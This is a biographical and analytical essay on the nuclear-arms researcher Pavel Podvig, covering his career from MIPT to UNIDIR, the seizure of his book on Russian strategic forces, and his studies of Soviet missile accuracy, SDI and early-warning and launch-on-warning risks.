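# Pavel Podvig: his career and nuclear research, from Moscow physics to UNIDIR

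## From physics student to disarmament researcher

Pavel Podvig is a Russian analyst of nuclear weapons. He trained as a physicist in Moscow and now works in Geneva as a senior researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which studies how states can limit or give up their weapons. He also directs his own research project, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, and runs its website, RussianForces.org, which covers Russia's nuclear arsenal and the policy behind it.

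Much of his work concerns Russia's strategic, or long-range, nuclear forces, which consist of land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. He has also written at length about Russia's early-warning system, the satellites and radars that detect missiles launched at the country. In Geneva he has turned more to fissile material, chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. His other major subject there is verification, or checking whether a state has done what it promised about its weapons or materials.

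### MIPT and the Soviet opening

Podvig graduated with honours in 1988 from the Department of General and Applied Physics at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT). The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel describes MIPT as the Soviet Union's elite school for physicists going into nuclear weapons design in *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021), a long interview about his own career in arms control. Podvig stayed on for the postgraduate programme in physics, which he finished in 1992, and taught general physics at the institute from 1990 to 2001, according to his CV on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project website.

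While Podvig was a student, Soviet and American physicists were working together on arms control more closely than they ever had. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel recalled that quiet conversations between them went back to the first Pugwash conference in 1957, a meeting of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In the 1980s, the scientists began to run experiments together. Three of the physicists involved, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, tell that story in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026).

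It began in 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. In response, Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, organised a Committee of Soviet Scientists, which wrote an open letter asking American colleagues whether they still opposed such defences. The Federation of American Scientists, chaired by von Hippel, replied that they did, and the two groups started visiting each other. Velikhov then became a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985 and suspended Soviet nuclear tests that August.

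A moratorium on nuclear tests does little to reassure the other side if nobody can verify it. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. Three years later Velikhov got the use of a nuclear-armed Soviet cruiser, the *Slava*, for a day. A neutron detector strapped to the side of a helicopter picked up radiation from the plutonium in the ship's warheads at distances of up to 70 metres. This result bore directly on arms negotiations, because American negotiators had been refusing to discuss limits on sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles, arguing that no one could tell them from conventional ones without intrusive inspection.

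Roald Sagdeev, who succeeded Velikhov as head of the Soviet committee, proposed a new journal, *Science and Global Security*. He founded it in 1989 with von Hippel and Harold Feiveson of Princeton to publish technical work on arms control. Many papers from a joint study group on dismantling warheads appeared there. Podvig has edited the journal with Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser since February 2011.

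### The Center for Arms Control Studies

The older scientists also wanted successors. In 1991 von Hippel suggested to Velikhov a summer workshop that might interest MIPT's graduate students in arms control. According to *Citizen Scientist*, Velikhov asked Elena Loshchenkova, the executive director of his committee and an MIPT graduate, to find a willing faculty member. She found Anatoli Diakov, a specialist in laser physics, who then found the students. Diakov had been researching the technical side of disarmament since 1989, according to the Luxembourg Forum's *Diakov Anatoly*.

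The workshop became an annual event that moved from country to country. It also led to a permanent research group at MIPT, the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies (Center for Arms Control Studies for short). Diakov directed it, and the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, funded it. The staff were physicists who had changed subject. Eugene Miasnikov, for example, joined in 1992 after writing his dissertation on how polarised laser light travels through ocean water and working on observing the sea from aircraft and space, according to the center's *Eugene Miasnikov, Ph.D*.

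Stanford University, where Podvig later worked, has given two dates for the Center's founding. *Pavel Podvig receives Szilard Award*, a notice from CISAC, Stanford's security research centre, gives 1990 and describes Podvig as helping Diakov. Another CISAC notice gives 1991 and names Diakov and von Hippel as the founders, with "substantial help from Podvig". 1991 seems more likely. The workshop took place that year, and Podvig's CV lists him as starting at the Center that August. The Belfer Center's *Anatoli Diakov* also dates Diakov's directorship from 1991, as does the notice that gives 1990 for the founding. Diakov and a few students may already have been meeting in 1990, but that is a guess.

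Both notices describe the Center as Russia's first independent research organisation for the technical analysis of arms control. Its independence mattered more than its technical focus, because Soviet physicists had been analysing weapons and defences for the state for decades. Velikhov reviewed missile defence proposals at the Soviet leadership's request, his committee belonged to the Academy of Sciences, and he sought government approval before signing the agreement on seismic stations. Outsiders lacked even basic facts. Ozersk, the city that produced the first Soviet plutonium, did not appear on public maps, and no foreigner had visited it until Velikhov brought a delegation in 1989.

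Diakov's group could choose its own questions and publish the answers. In June 2001, for example, *U.S.-Russian Relations in Nuclear Arms Reductions* (Diakov, Romashkin and colleagues, 2001), which Podvig wrote with four others, assessed the state of nuclear reductions between the two countries and where they might go next. The PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, also helped open up the subject. The Carnegie Corporation's *Can a New Generation of Experts Restore Nuclear Security?* (2019) describes it as the first domestic forum to discuss nuclear security openly with the Russian public after the Cold War. That claim is about public debate, so it doesn't conflict with Stanford's claim about technical research.

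The Center's foreign funding made it independent but also vulnerable. In 2016, Diakov and his colleagues shut it down rather than comply with a demand that groups with foreign funding declare themselves foreign agents. Von Hippel calls the closure "a real loss".

### Between Moscow and the United States

Podvig worked at the Center from August 1991 to August 2004. He studied missile defence, the history and condition of the strategic nuclear forces, the early-warning system, and relations between Russia and the United States. In 1992, 1994 and 1997 he was also a research fellow in the Security Studies Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His subjects there included Russia's early-warning satellites and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited American and Soviet missile defences.

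Podvig dates the start of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project to 1995. Its main early product was a reference book on the Russian arsenal, which he edited. It came out in Moscow in 1998, and MIT Press published it in English in 2001. The book brought the project to the attention of the Russian security services, and in 2000 Podvig left for the United States.

Podvig went to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which von Hippel had helped to found and which does technical research on nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and fissile material. He was a visiting researcher there from September 2000, a research fellow from January 2002 to September 2003, and a visitor again for the first half of 2004. He kept his position at the Center in Moscow throughout, and in 2002 and 2003 he gave its lecture course on the technical aspects of disarmament and non-proliferation. In 2003 and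 2004 he also taught at Princeton, as a preceptor (a leader of discussion classes) in von Hippel's course on science, technology and public policy.

Von Hippel calls Podvig one of the Princeton group's "post-docs", which could suggest that he has a doctorate in physics. The only doctorate on his CV is a PhD in political science, received in 2004 from the Institute of World Economy and International Relations, a large foreign affairs research institute in Moscow. For physics, the CV lists his 1988 degree, which UNIDIR describes as a master's, and the 1992 postgraduate programme, with no degree attached. The combination of physics and political science suits his subject, because estimating what a radar can detect isn't enough to predict what a government will do with the information.

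### Stanford and the Szilard award

In 2004 Podvig moved to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), where scientists and social scientists work together. He was a research associate there until 2010, and his research included the Russian nuclear complex, the danger of accidental missile launch and the military uses of space. He taught a seminar on nuclear weapons and proliferation in spring 2007 and was the centre's acting associate director for research in 2008 and 2009.

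He also sat on the board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear and other man-made dangers, from 2001 to 2008, serving as vice chair for the last two and a half years. In 2008 he chaired the American Physical Society's Committee on International Freedom of Scientists.

The American Physical Society gave Podvig and Diakov its Leo Szilard Lectureship Award for 2008. Its Forum on Physics and Society created the award in 1974 in memory of Szilard, a physicist who worked on the first nuclear reactor and later campaigned for arms control. The award honours physicists who have used physics for the good of society, and the society expects winners to lecture in the following year, especially to physicists early in their careers. According to the citation, the two men received it for establishing a centre for the scientific study of arms control, producing "landmark analyses",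 and showing "courage in supporting open discussion of international security in Russia". Podvig spoke at the society's meeting in St. Louis on 14 April 2008. He began the abstract of his talk (Podvig 2008, *Leo Szilard Lectureship Award Talk*) by observing that attention had moved away from the confrontation between the superpowers.

On his return, Podvig (2008) wrote in a short post about the prize that Diakov "deserves most of the credit for setting up the Center". The history supports this. In his account of how the group began, von Hippel names Velikhov, Loshchenkova and Diakov, and mentions the graduate students only collectively. In 1991 Podvig was a postgraduate three years past his first degree. Stanford's "substantial help" is probably a fair description of his part in the founding. He has a stronger claim to the second ground in the citation, because he led the project that produced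 the book on the Russian arsenal.

### Geneva

Podvig joined the International Panel on Fissile Materials in 2009. The panel is a group of independent experts from several countries who track the world's stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium and propose ways to reduce them. Von Hippel co-founded this body too, as Hughes notes in introducing an oral history interview with him. In September 2010 Podvig returned to the Princeton program, this time to work on the panel's research. He has co-written the chapters on global stocks and production of fissile material in recent yearbooks of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and he counts the panel's blog among his own projects.

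UNIDIR hired Podvig as a consultant from January to December 2011 to evaluate international nuclear security programmes. He became a senior researcher there in January 2012. His unit, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, supports disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, according to UNIDIR's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

Podvig kept working for Princeton after he began working for UNIDIR. Around 2020, von Hippel described him as based in Geneva and splitting his time equally between UNIDIR projects and the Princeton program. He continues the Russian Nuclear Forces Project alongside both jobs, which is why CISAC's *Pavel Podvig* can call him an "independent analyst" while also listing his UN post. Since 2025 he has also belonged to EXPAND, a network of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament.

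UNIDIR's undated staff page, *Pavel Podvig*, lists him as a senior researcher, as does his CV, whose latest entry is a talk in January 2026. More recent evidence indicates that he is still active there. On 18 November 2026 the institute announced UNIDIR's *Nuclear threats are inadmissible* (2026), an event at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, to present early results from a study of how the world reacts to nuclear threats. Eight days later, in *The limits of nuclear threats*, Podvig (2026) referred to that study as "our work". He wrote the piece for a German magazine and published the English text in the newsletter of his Russian Nuclear Forces Project.

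## The open record of the Russian nuclear arsenal

### A foreign handbook

In 1991, Podvig and other young scientists at the Center for Arms Control Studies looked for information about Soviet nuclear weapons and found almost nothing in Russian. Few Russians could get hold of the foreign books that had figures, so the group translated *Soviet Nuclear Weapons*, a handbook by Thomas Cochran and three co-authors at the Natural Resources Defense Council. Podvig edited the translation, the Council paid for it, and a Moscow publisher brought it out in 1992. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *About the project*, it was the first Russian-language book in open circulation to describe the Soviet arsenal. That page counts the translation as the start of the project and dates its founding to 1991, but Podvig elsewhere gives 1995.

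Robert Norris, who co-wrote the handbook, explained in a later review, *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (Norris, 2002), that almost all of its figures came from official Western sources, mostly American. He and his colleagues searched congressional testimony and contractors' documents, and sent thousands of freedom of information requests to the CIA and other agencies. They also used *Soviet Military Power*, a Pentagon series that many analysts dismissed as propaganda. Russians who used the handbook to learn what missiles their country had were therefore relying mostly on information that American officials had released.

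### Writing a Russian one

Podvig told Reuters (1998) that while translating, the group came to think some of the American details were outdated or wrong. In 1996 he began leading a team of seven to write a replacement. Timur Kadyshev, Eugene Miasnikov and Maxim Tarasenko worked with him at the Center, Oleg Bukharin was at Princeton, and Boris Zhelezov and Igor Sutyagin came from the USA and Canada Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. American foundations paid for the work. Anatoli Diakov, the Center's director, said he would have preferred Russian money, but none was available.

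The authors used only open sources, mainly Russian ones. Holdsworth (2002), in *The return of big brother*, says these included approved interviews with people in the military and the nuclear industry. Using only open sources was also meant to protect the authors. None of the seven had a security clearance, and Podvig told Holdsworth that they couldn't have divulged secrets because "we had no idea what those secrets were". That defence is flawed, because someone who puts together enough published facts may work out something the state has classified, and can't know this without a list of the secrets.

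Perhaps for that reason, the authors spent 18 months having serving and former officers check the manuscript. Vladimir Byelous, a reserve major-general who had spent his career in the nuclear forces, told Reuters that he advised them to delete some passages and anecdotes that could have got them into trouble. Material on the structure of the forces and on military doctrine was also cut. Norris later wrote that the authorities forced these cuts, but Podvig said at the launch that nobody had officially censored the book. The authors had reason to follow Byelous's advice, because two men were then facing espionage charges after publishing military details.

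The book came out in Moscow in November 1998, in a print run of 2,000. It covers the history of the strategic nuclear forces, the political and military leadership, command and control, the factories that make warheads, and each type of missile, submarine and bomber. It also has chapters on air and missile defence and on nuclear testing, with a list of every Soviet test, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *The book*. The material is arranged by weapon and facility, so a reader can look up a single missile. Norris particularly liked an appendix that matches Russian and Western names. The largest Soviet missile, for example, is the R-36M in Russia, the SS-18 in the United States, Satan to NATO and the RS-20 in the START arms treaty.

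### The seizure

The book sold well in the military and the atomic energy ministry. On 26 October 1999, the Kaluga regional branch of the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, opened a criminal case alleging that the book contained state secrets. The date comes from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Sutyagin v. Russia* (2011). FSB agents searched Podvig's flat and offices and took all the unsold copies they could find, along with computers and working materials.

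The investigation extended beyond the seven authors. Whitmore (1999), in *Agents search US activist's Moscow apartment*, reported that on 27 October about ten agents spent seven hours searching the Moscow flat of Josh Handler, a Princeton doctoral student who had written about how Russia stored its warheads. Handler was a guest of the institute where Sutyagin worked.

In May 2002 the FSB returned the books, computers and papers. In its own account, the project describes this as an admission that the allegations were groundless. The return suggests that the FSB no longer thought it had a case, but it did not establish that the book contained no secrets. MIT Press had already published an English translation by then, so the seizure could no longer keep the contents from anyone who read English.

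### The case against Sutyagin

The FSB searched Sutyagin's flat the day after it opened the case about the book, but the charges that sent him to prison concerned other work. On 29 October 1999 it opened a second case, for treason in the form of espionage, merged it with the first and detained him. The final charges, in September 2000, listed 38 topics on which he had allegedly sold material to Alternative Futures, a British consultancy. Prosecutors said that the firm was a cover for American intelligence and that he had met its representatives seven times in 1998 and 1999. According to Osborn (2004), in *Putin is accused of return to dictatorship after 'rigged' spy trial*, Sutyagin did not deny working for the firm to supplement his salary. He said everything he gave the firm came from published sources.

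The charges against Sutyagin were separate, but they gave the book's authors reason to worry. Prosecutors accused him of gathering secrets partly by "analysing and systematising" published information, which also fairly describes how the seven had written the book.

In December 2001 the first court to hear the case, the Kaluga Regional Court, found the charges too vague for Sutyagin to know what he was accused of. The experts who judged his material secret had relied on a classified Defence Ministry order that he was not allowed to see. In February 2000 a panel of military experts had called his information on the future structure of the strategic nuclear forces top secret. That August another panel from the same headquarters had called it untrue and not secret. The judges nevertheless sent the case back for more investigation and kept him in custody. Podvig told Holdsworth that everyone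 involved was too frightened of the FSB to let Sutyagin go.

A Moscow jury convicted Sutyagin in a closed trial on 5 April 2004, and the court sentenced him to 15 years, the longest sentence for treason since Soviet times, according to Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the case of Igor Sutiagin* (2004). Russia's Supreme Court rejected his appeal that August. He was released in July 2010, when Russia exchanged him and three other prisoners for ten alleged Russian agents at Vienna airport, Joselow reported in *Russia, US, Swap Prisoners in Spy Case* (2010). He signed a confession as part of the deal, according to the Nuclear Resister's *Igor Sutyagin Freed in “Spy” Swap* (2010). Because he signed it to get out of prison, the confession is poor evidence that he was guilty.

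In May 2011 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had violated Sutyagin's rights to liberty and to a fair trial, and ordered Russia to pay him 20,000 euros. The court ruled on how Russia had held and tried him and did not settle whether any of his material was secret. Human Rights Watch's *Spymania* includes his case among about ten that the security services brought against researchers, journalists and others from 1995 onwards. Investigators repeatedly refused to check whether the material was already public. Sutyagin's imprisonment also led Podvig to take up his post at Princeton, according to Holdsworth.

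### The English edition

Podvig did most of the updating for the 2001 MIT Press edition and wrote its afterword. Norris, whose handbook the Russians had set out to replace, called the edition essential reading and admired its 70 pages of footnotes. His only complaint about the presentation was the lack of photographs.

In *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a review for a non-proliferation journal, Sokov (2002) called the book an encyclopedia. He valued its independence, since many other Russian books on the subject were by former weapons designers, who favoured their own firms' products. But he thought a reference book had no room for the bargaining between rival designers and ministries that often shaped Soviet decisions about missiles.

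Both reviewers also repeated the authors' forecast that Russia would be down to about 1,000 strategic warheads by around 2010, as Soviet-built missiles wore out. Sokov thought it might happen sooner. The forecast proved too low, as Russia still declared 1,549 in September 2022.

### The website

Podvig's work on RussianForces.org shows that the lifespan of old missiles is still the hardest thing to estimate. The site's blog has covered the strategic forces since 2005, including exercises, treaty data and new weapons. For years he could check his estimates against the figures Russia declared under New START, the treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia made its last declaration in September 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

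In the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Notes on the status of Russian strategic nuclear forces in 2026*, posted in January 2026, Podvig tried to update the count. The difficulty was the R-36M2, the last version of the SS-18, which carries ten warheads. Russia has 46 silos for it. They look intact, but it is hard to tell whether they still hold working missiles.

Podvig thinks the silos for these missiles are probably empty. The youngest of the missiles are more than 33 years old, and the Rocket Forces had said they would last 30. A Ukrainian plant built them, and Ukrainian experts stopped helping to maintain them after 2014. The last test flight he could find was in 2013. If the silos are empty, his count of missiles and bombers also comes fairly close to the 540 that Russia declared in 2022.

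To get from missiles to warheads he had to guess how many each one carries:

| Weapon | Number | Warheads assumed on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yars, mobile | 180 | 4 | 720 |
| Yars, in silos | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Topol-M | 78 | 1 | 78 |
| Avangard | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Bulava (submarine) | 128 | 3 | 384 |
| R-29RM (submarine) | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| Bombers | 57 | 1 | 57 |
| Total | 575 | | 1,531 |

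With full loads, the total would be 2,115. Podvig chose the lower loads, "rather arbitrarily" as he puts it, because he believes that Russia was staying within the treaty limit. The 1,531 figure is therefore not evidence that Russia was complying. The number of launchers is more certain.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, published in May 2026, still lists 40 SS-18s with 400 warheads. Podvig calls the team behind those estimates the best source for nuclear numbers but disagrees with them on this point. He had written that a missile in a silo has essentially no moving parts. When colleagues reminded him that the R-36M2 stands ready with its gyroscopes spinning, he added their correction to the post. If anything, the correction helps his case, since spinning parts wear out.

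### The window of vulnerability

Sokov had wanted to know more about how the Soviet leadership made its decisions. Podvig found some answers in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The Hoover Institution at Stanford holds ten boxes of these papers, including notes that Kataev took at the time and copies of official documents. David Hoffman, who discovered the collection, pointed Podvig to it.

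In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used the papers to test a fear that had shaped American policy. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began fitting its land-based missiles with several warheads, each aimed at its own target. American analysts calculated that it would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of the American land-based missiles by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. They warned that the United States would face a "window of vulnerability" until new American missiles arrived later in the 1980s. Team B, a panel set up in 1976 to challenge the intelligence agencies' estimates, helped to spread the view that Moscow was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Many people doubted these claims even then, and a presidential commission concluded in 1983 that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, but nobody outside the Soviet Union had Soviet data.

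The calculation depends on accuracy, because a missile silo can survive all but a very close explosion. Analysts measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle in which half the warheads land. If the misses scatter evenly around the target, the share landing within a distance R of it is 1 − 2^−(R/CEP)². For example, if a warhead has to land within 300 metres to destroy a silo, 63 per cent of warheads come close enough with a CEP of 250 metres, but only 32 per cent do with a CEP of 400 metres.

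American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of the improved missiles that the Soviet Union began testing in 1977, putting their CEP at 220 to 280 metres. Podvig found flight-test results and the Soviet planners' own figures in Kataev's papers. These gave a CEP of about 350 to 430 metres. The Soviet Union reached 220 metres only with missiles it deployed in the late 1980s.

Soviet engineers recorded the maximum error, so Podvig divided their figures by 2.3 to get the CEP. The test flights were also shorter than those in a real attack would have been, and he lacked the details to correct for that. The results have some support from American intelligence analysts, who in 1985 revised their figure for one of the missiles, the SS-19, from about 220 metres to about 390.

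Podvig then modelled an attack with two warheads on each American silo. When he used the accuracy and warhead yields from the American intelligence estimates, his results roughly matched theirs, so the disagreement comes from the data, not the method. When he used the Soviet data, he found that the Soviet Union had barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

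American estimates also overstated how well Soviet missiles could survive an attack. Most put the strength of Soviet silos at 5,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, and some put it at 15,000 or more. In Kataev's figures for 1979, only 24 per cent of silos could withstand 1,500, the highest level, and about 41 per cent could withstand no more than 150. Podvig estimated that some 300 Soviet land-based missiles would have survived an American first strike, while American intelligence had expected about 650.

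Soviet leaders could have wanted a first-strike force and failed to build one, so Podvig also looked at where the money and effort went. Soviet engineers worked hard on missiles that could still launch after a nuclear attack on their silos, and on mobile missiles that an enemy would struggle to find. They also tested a guided warhead that would have made their missiles much more accurate, but shelved it in 1980. He concluded that Moscow had neither a plan for winning a nuclear war nor the weapons to win one, and that the build-up came mostly from the inertia of its arms industry.

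The evidence on capability is very strong. The evidence on intentions is good but less complete, because Kataev worked on the defence industry and his papers show more about what the Soviet Union built than about how its generals planned to use it. Early responses were friendly. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008) called the article "fabulous" and did not dispute the numbers. Joshua Pollack did not dispute them either in Arms Control Wonk's *Nothing New Beneath The Sun* (2008), where he compared the American fears to a British panic of the 1840s, when steamships seemed to have opened the coast to a French invasion.

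### Star Wars

Podvig used the Kataev papers again in a larger argument about why the Cold War ended. According to one popular account, President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, forced the Soviet Union to make concessions by confronting it with a technological race it could not afford. Other historians think the causes were mainly inside the Soviet Union. Some think SDI helped but was secondary.

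In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig (2017) concluded that SDI was a hindrance. The article appeared in *Science and Global Security*, which he co-edits. Two anonymous reviewers commented on a draft, and Zia Mian, a fellow editor, helped edit it.

The Soviet Union at first tried to match the American programme. In July 1985 its leaders approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based missile defences and the other on space weapons. Podvig's findings about them do not fit the popular account of a ruinous race. He found that most of the larger projects were older ones, which the defence industry had bundled together to get money more reliably. Most of the rest never got beyond paper research, and nobody had committed to deploying anything.

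The Skif project, a planned space laser for attacking satellites, shows how the politics changed. In 1985 the government ordered its builders to rush a mock-up into orbit. By early 1987 Gorbachev wanted an arms agreement, and a state commission cancelled every onboard experiment that might look like a weapons test. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, which probably spared the Soviet Union a diplomatic embarrassment.

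By then Soviet planners had found a cheaper answer to an American missile shield. In October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit broke down over missile defence, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat it. The proposals included missiles that burned out faster, missiles that spun so that a laser could not heat one spot, better decoys, and weapons to attack the American satellites. By Soviet estimates, one package of anti-satellite projects cost less than 1 per cent as much as the space weapons programme of 1985. The Soviet leadership, confident that its missiles could get through a shield, stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

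Podvig's argument that SDI did not bring the Soviet Union back to the negotiating table is persuasive, because Soviet positions hardly changed between 1983 and the return to talks. His claim that the response to SDI put no measurable strain on the Soviet economy is weaker. He warns in a note that figures for Soviet military spending are very unreliable, so he judged the scale of programmes by test flights and deployed hardware instead. This method would miss money spent on research that never led to either.

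The Soviet Union also did not conclude from SDI that missiles were a bad investment. In 1987 Soviet designers began work on a missile called Albatros, with a gliding warhead meant to evade American defences. They dropped the original missile in 1989, but its replacement became the Topol-M. The glider flew in 1990 and again in 2004, and Russia now deploys its descendant as Avangard. Podvig's count for January 2026 includes both the Topol-M and Avangard.

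## Missile warning, accidental launch and the Dead Hand

A country that expects to lose many of its missiles in their silos can try to fire them before the attack lands. In this option, called launch on warning, leaders order a retaliatory strike after satellites or radars detect the incoming missiles. This makes a surprise attack less tempting, because the attacker may hit empty silos. It also leaves the leaders only minutes to decide, based on little more than early-warning data. If the data are wrong, the leaders could start a nuclear war by mistake. Podvig has studied this danger since the early 1990s and has changed his mind about how the Soviet Union dealt with it.

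### The warning satellites

Podvig began with Russia's early-warning satellites. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994), he used their published orbits to work out what they could detect and which still worked.

A rocket's exhaust plume gives off so much infrared radiation that a satellite can detect it without an especially sensitive sensor, but the plume is hard to tell apart from sunlight reflected by clouds. Soviet engineers avoided this problem by pointing each satellite's sensor past the edge of the Earth, so that the plume stood out against cold space.

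For this to work, the line from the satellite through the missile has to clear the clouds on the far side. Suppose that the missile has reached the height where its engine burns out, and that from there the satellite is at an angle a above the horizontal. Beyond the missile, the line of sight dips at the same angle. Its closest distance to the centre of the Earth is (Earth radius + burnout height) × cos(a), which must be more than the Earth's radius plus the height of the clouds. The largest usable angle therefore satisfies

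cos(a) = (Earth radius + cloud height) / (Earth radius + burnout height)

With an Earth radius of 6,378 km, clouds at 10 km and burnout at 200 km, the right-hand side is 6,388 / 6,578, or 0.971, and a is about 14 degrees. Podvig gave 12 to 15 degrees and used 15 as his cut-off. This cut-off is slightly strict for missiles that burn out at 300 km, the top of his altitude range, where the formula gives 17 degrees.

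Near the highest point of its orbit, almost 40,000 km up, one satellite could cover a strip of land about 3,000 km wide. The satellites followed long elliptical orbits, going round the Earth twice a day, and only one of the two passes gave the right angle on the American missile fields. That pass lasted about eight hours, but around sunset direct sunlight could cut the useful time to about 160 minutes. Nine satellites spaced 160 minutes apart cover exactly 24 hours. Most of them could watch for longer than 160 minutes, so the system could lose a few and still work.

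By May 1993 the Soviet Union and Russia had launched more than 70 of these satellites, most of which had long since stopped working. To find the working ones, Podvig looked for station-keeping, the small engine burns that hold a satellite on its proper track. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly disturbs the orbits, so operators started each satellite with an orbital period of 717.5 minutes, half a minute shorter than the period needed for two orbits a day. Its ground track drifted east, then drifted back as the period gradually lengthened. After 70 to 90 days the operators had to correct the orbit. A satellite that missed this correction had probably failed.

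Podvig found a working satellite in each of the nine positions, although he had no record of a manoeuvre by one that was launched the previous November. Two older satellites, Cosmos 1974 and Cosmos 2001, had missed their expected manoeuvres. Checking for manoeuvres is a good way to identify dead satellites, because a satellite that stops correcting its orbit soon loses its view of the missile fields. It can't show whether the sensors on a manoeuvring satellite still work.

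Even with all nine satellites working, the system covered only the American missile fields and some Chinese ones. It could not detect missiles launched from submarines at sea, or tactical missiles, which burned out too low to show up against space. It also gave little information about where a missile had come from or was heading.

Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, covered the radars as well as the satellites and found that the Soviet Union had never had a complete system. Of the first 13 satellites, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Until 1983 each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 destroyed themselves this way. When the Soviet Union broke up, many of the radars were left outside Russia. Latvia had an unfinished one demolished in 1995 and an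 older one on the same site shut down in 1998. Many people feared that the gaps in Russia's warning system would lead it to make a fatal mistake. Podvig thought this unlikely, because the Soviet military had only ever required the system to detect a massive attack, and it could still do that.

### Unequal warning times

Four years later, Podvig developed this into a full argument about accidents in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), where he explained why a false warning is harder to guard against than a rogue officer or a faulty circuit. Designers can anticipate and block an unauthorised launch because it doesn't look like a normal one, but a false warning sets off the same steps as a real attack.

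He then compared how much warning each country would have. American submarines can fire from close to Russia, and their missiles would arrive in about 15 minutes or less, while missiles from Russian submarines need about 25 minutes to reach the United States. The United States also has radars in Greenland, Britain and Alaska, which detect missiles early in their flight. Russian radars are much closer to the targets they protect. In most scenarios the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might detect nothing until 20 minutes before impact, and might not have confirmation until 15 or even 10 minutes before.

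That is too little time to check the data, reach the president and send orders, unless everyone is already expecting an attack. Soviet planners are believed to have assumed that an attack would come only in a crisis, when they could disperse mobile missiles and submarines and move leaders to bunkers. Podvig concluded that in peacetime Russia did not, and could not, rely on its early-warning system to launch on warning.

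### Whether to repair the system

Several American experts wanted to help Russia repair the system. Geoffrey Forden, who had co-written an article on false alarms with Podvig in 2000, published a set of measures in 2001. By Podvig's account, such proposals assume that poor warning makes an accident more likely. There is good evidence for this from November 1979, when training tapes that simulated a massive Soviet strike got into American warning computers. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, spotted the error by checking its satellite data. A country without a reliable second source can't make that check. In a crisis, a good system could also reassure leaders that nobody had attacked them.

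Podvig thought that repairing Russia's missile warning system could increase the risk of a mistaken launch. That risk is the chance of a serious false alarm multiplied by the chance that leaders act on it. Better equipment should make false alarms less likely, but it may make leaders more likely to act on one. Russian officers had watched their system decline for years and had learned to doubt it. A sudden repair would restore their confidence before they knew how well the new equipment worked. He thought false alarms were less likely in the United States, but that officers there were more likely to believe one.

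He was also wary of new connections, such as sensors beside missile silos or a live exchange of warning data. If a sensor stopped sending data in a crisis, officers might suspect tampering. If one country detected a launch that the other had not reported, the exchange could cause the alarm it was meant to prevent.

Podvig did not estimate either probability, so he could not show which effect was larger. His argument is strongest for peacetime. He accepted that Russia probably could launch on warning in a crisis, when frightened officers might set their doubts aside. But he argued that governments choose to enter crises, and may do so more readily if they think a warning system will help manage them.

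### Five hundred warheads

Another popular proposal was for each side to keep only about 500 warheads on alert and hold the rest in reserve. Some supporters hoped that neither side could then destroy the other's missiles in a first strike, so neither would need to launch on warning. Podvig tested this by modelling an American surprise attack on the Russian force of 2005 and on two smaller forces.

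Podvig used the formula for missile accuracy that he later applied to the "window of vulnerability". He assumed that 10 per cent of missiles fail and that in 5 per cent of cases the first warhead to arrive destroys the second. The most powerful American submarine warhead, with a CEP of 100 metres, can destroy a silo from 320 metres away. Two of them would destroy it with a probability of 98.5 per cent, so an average of 0.6 out of 40 silos would survive.

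| Russian force | Land-based missiles | Expected to survive | American alert warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2005 | 524 | 7.4 | 969 |
| About 500 warheads, mostly in silos | 140 | 2.0 | 296 |
| About 500 warheads, mostly mobile missiles | 329 | 4.1 | 233 |

The cuts give the attacker fewer warheads but also fewer targets, so Russia ends up slightly worse off and has as much reason as before to launch on warning. Podvig cautioned that the figures were meant for comparing forces and did not prove that a disarming strike would work. The figures depend heavily on his assumptions that most mobile missiles would be in their garrisons and that an attacker could wait until it had located the others. If the missiles were dispersed and hidden, an attacker would need about 2,000 warheads to blanket just one of their deployment areas.

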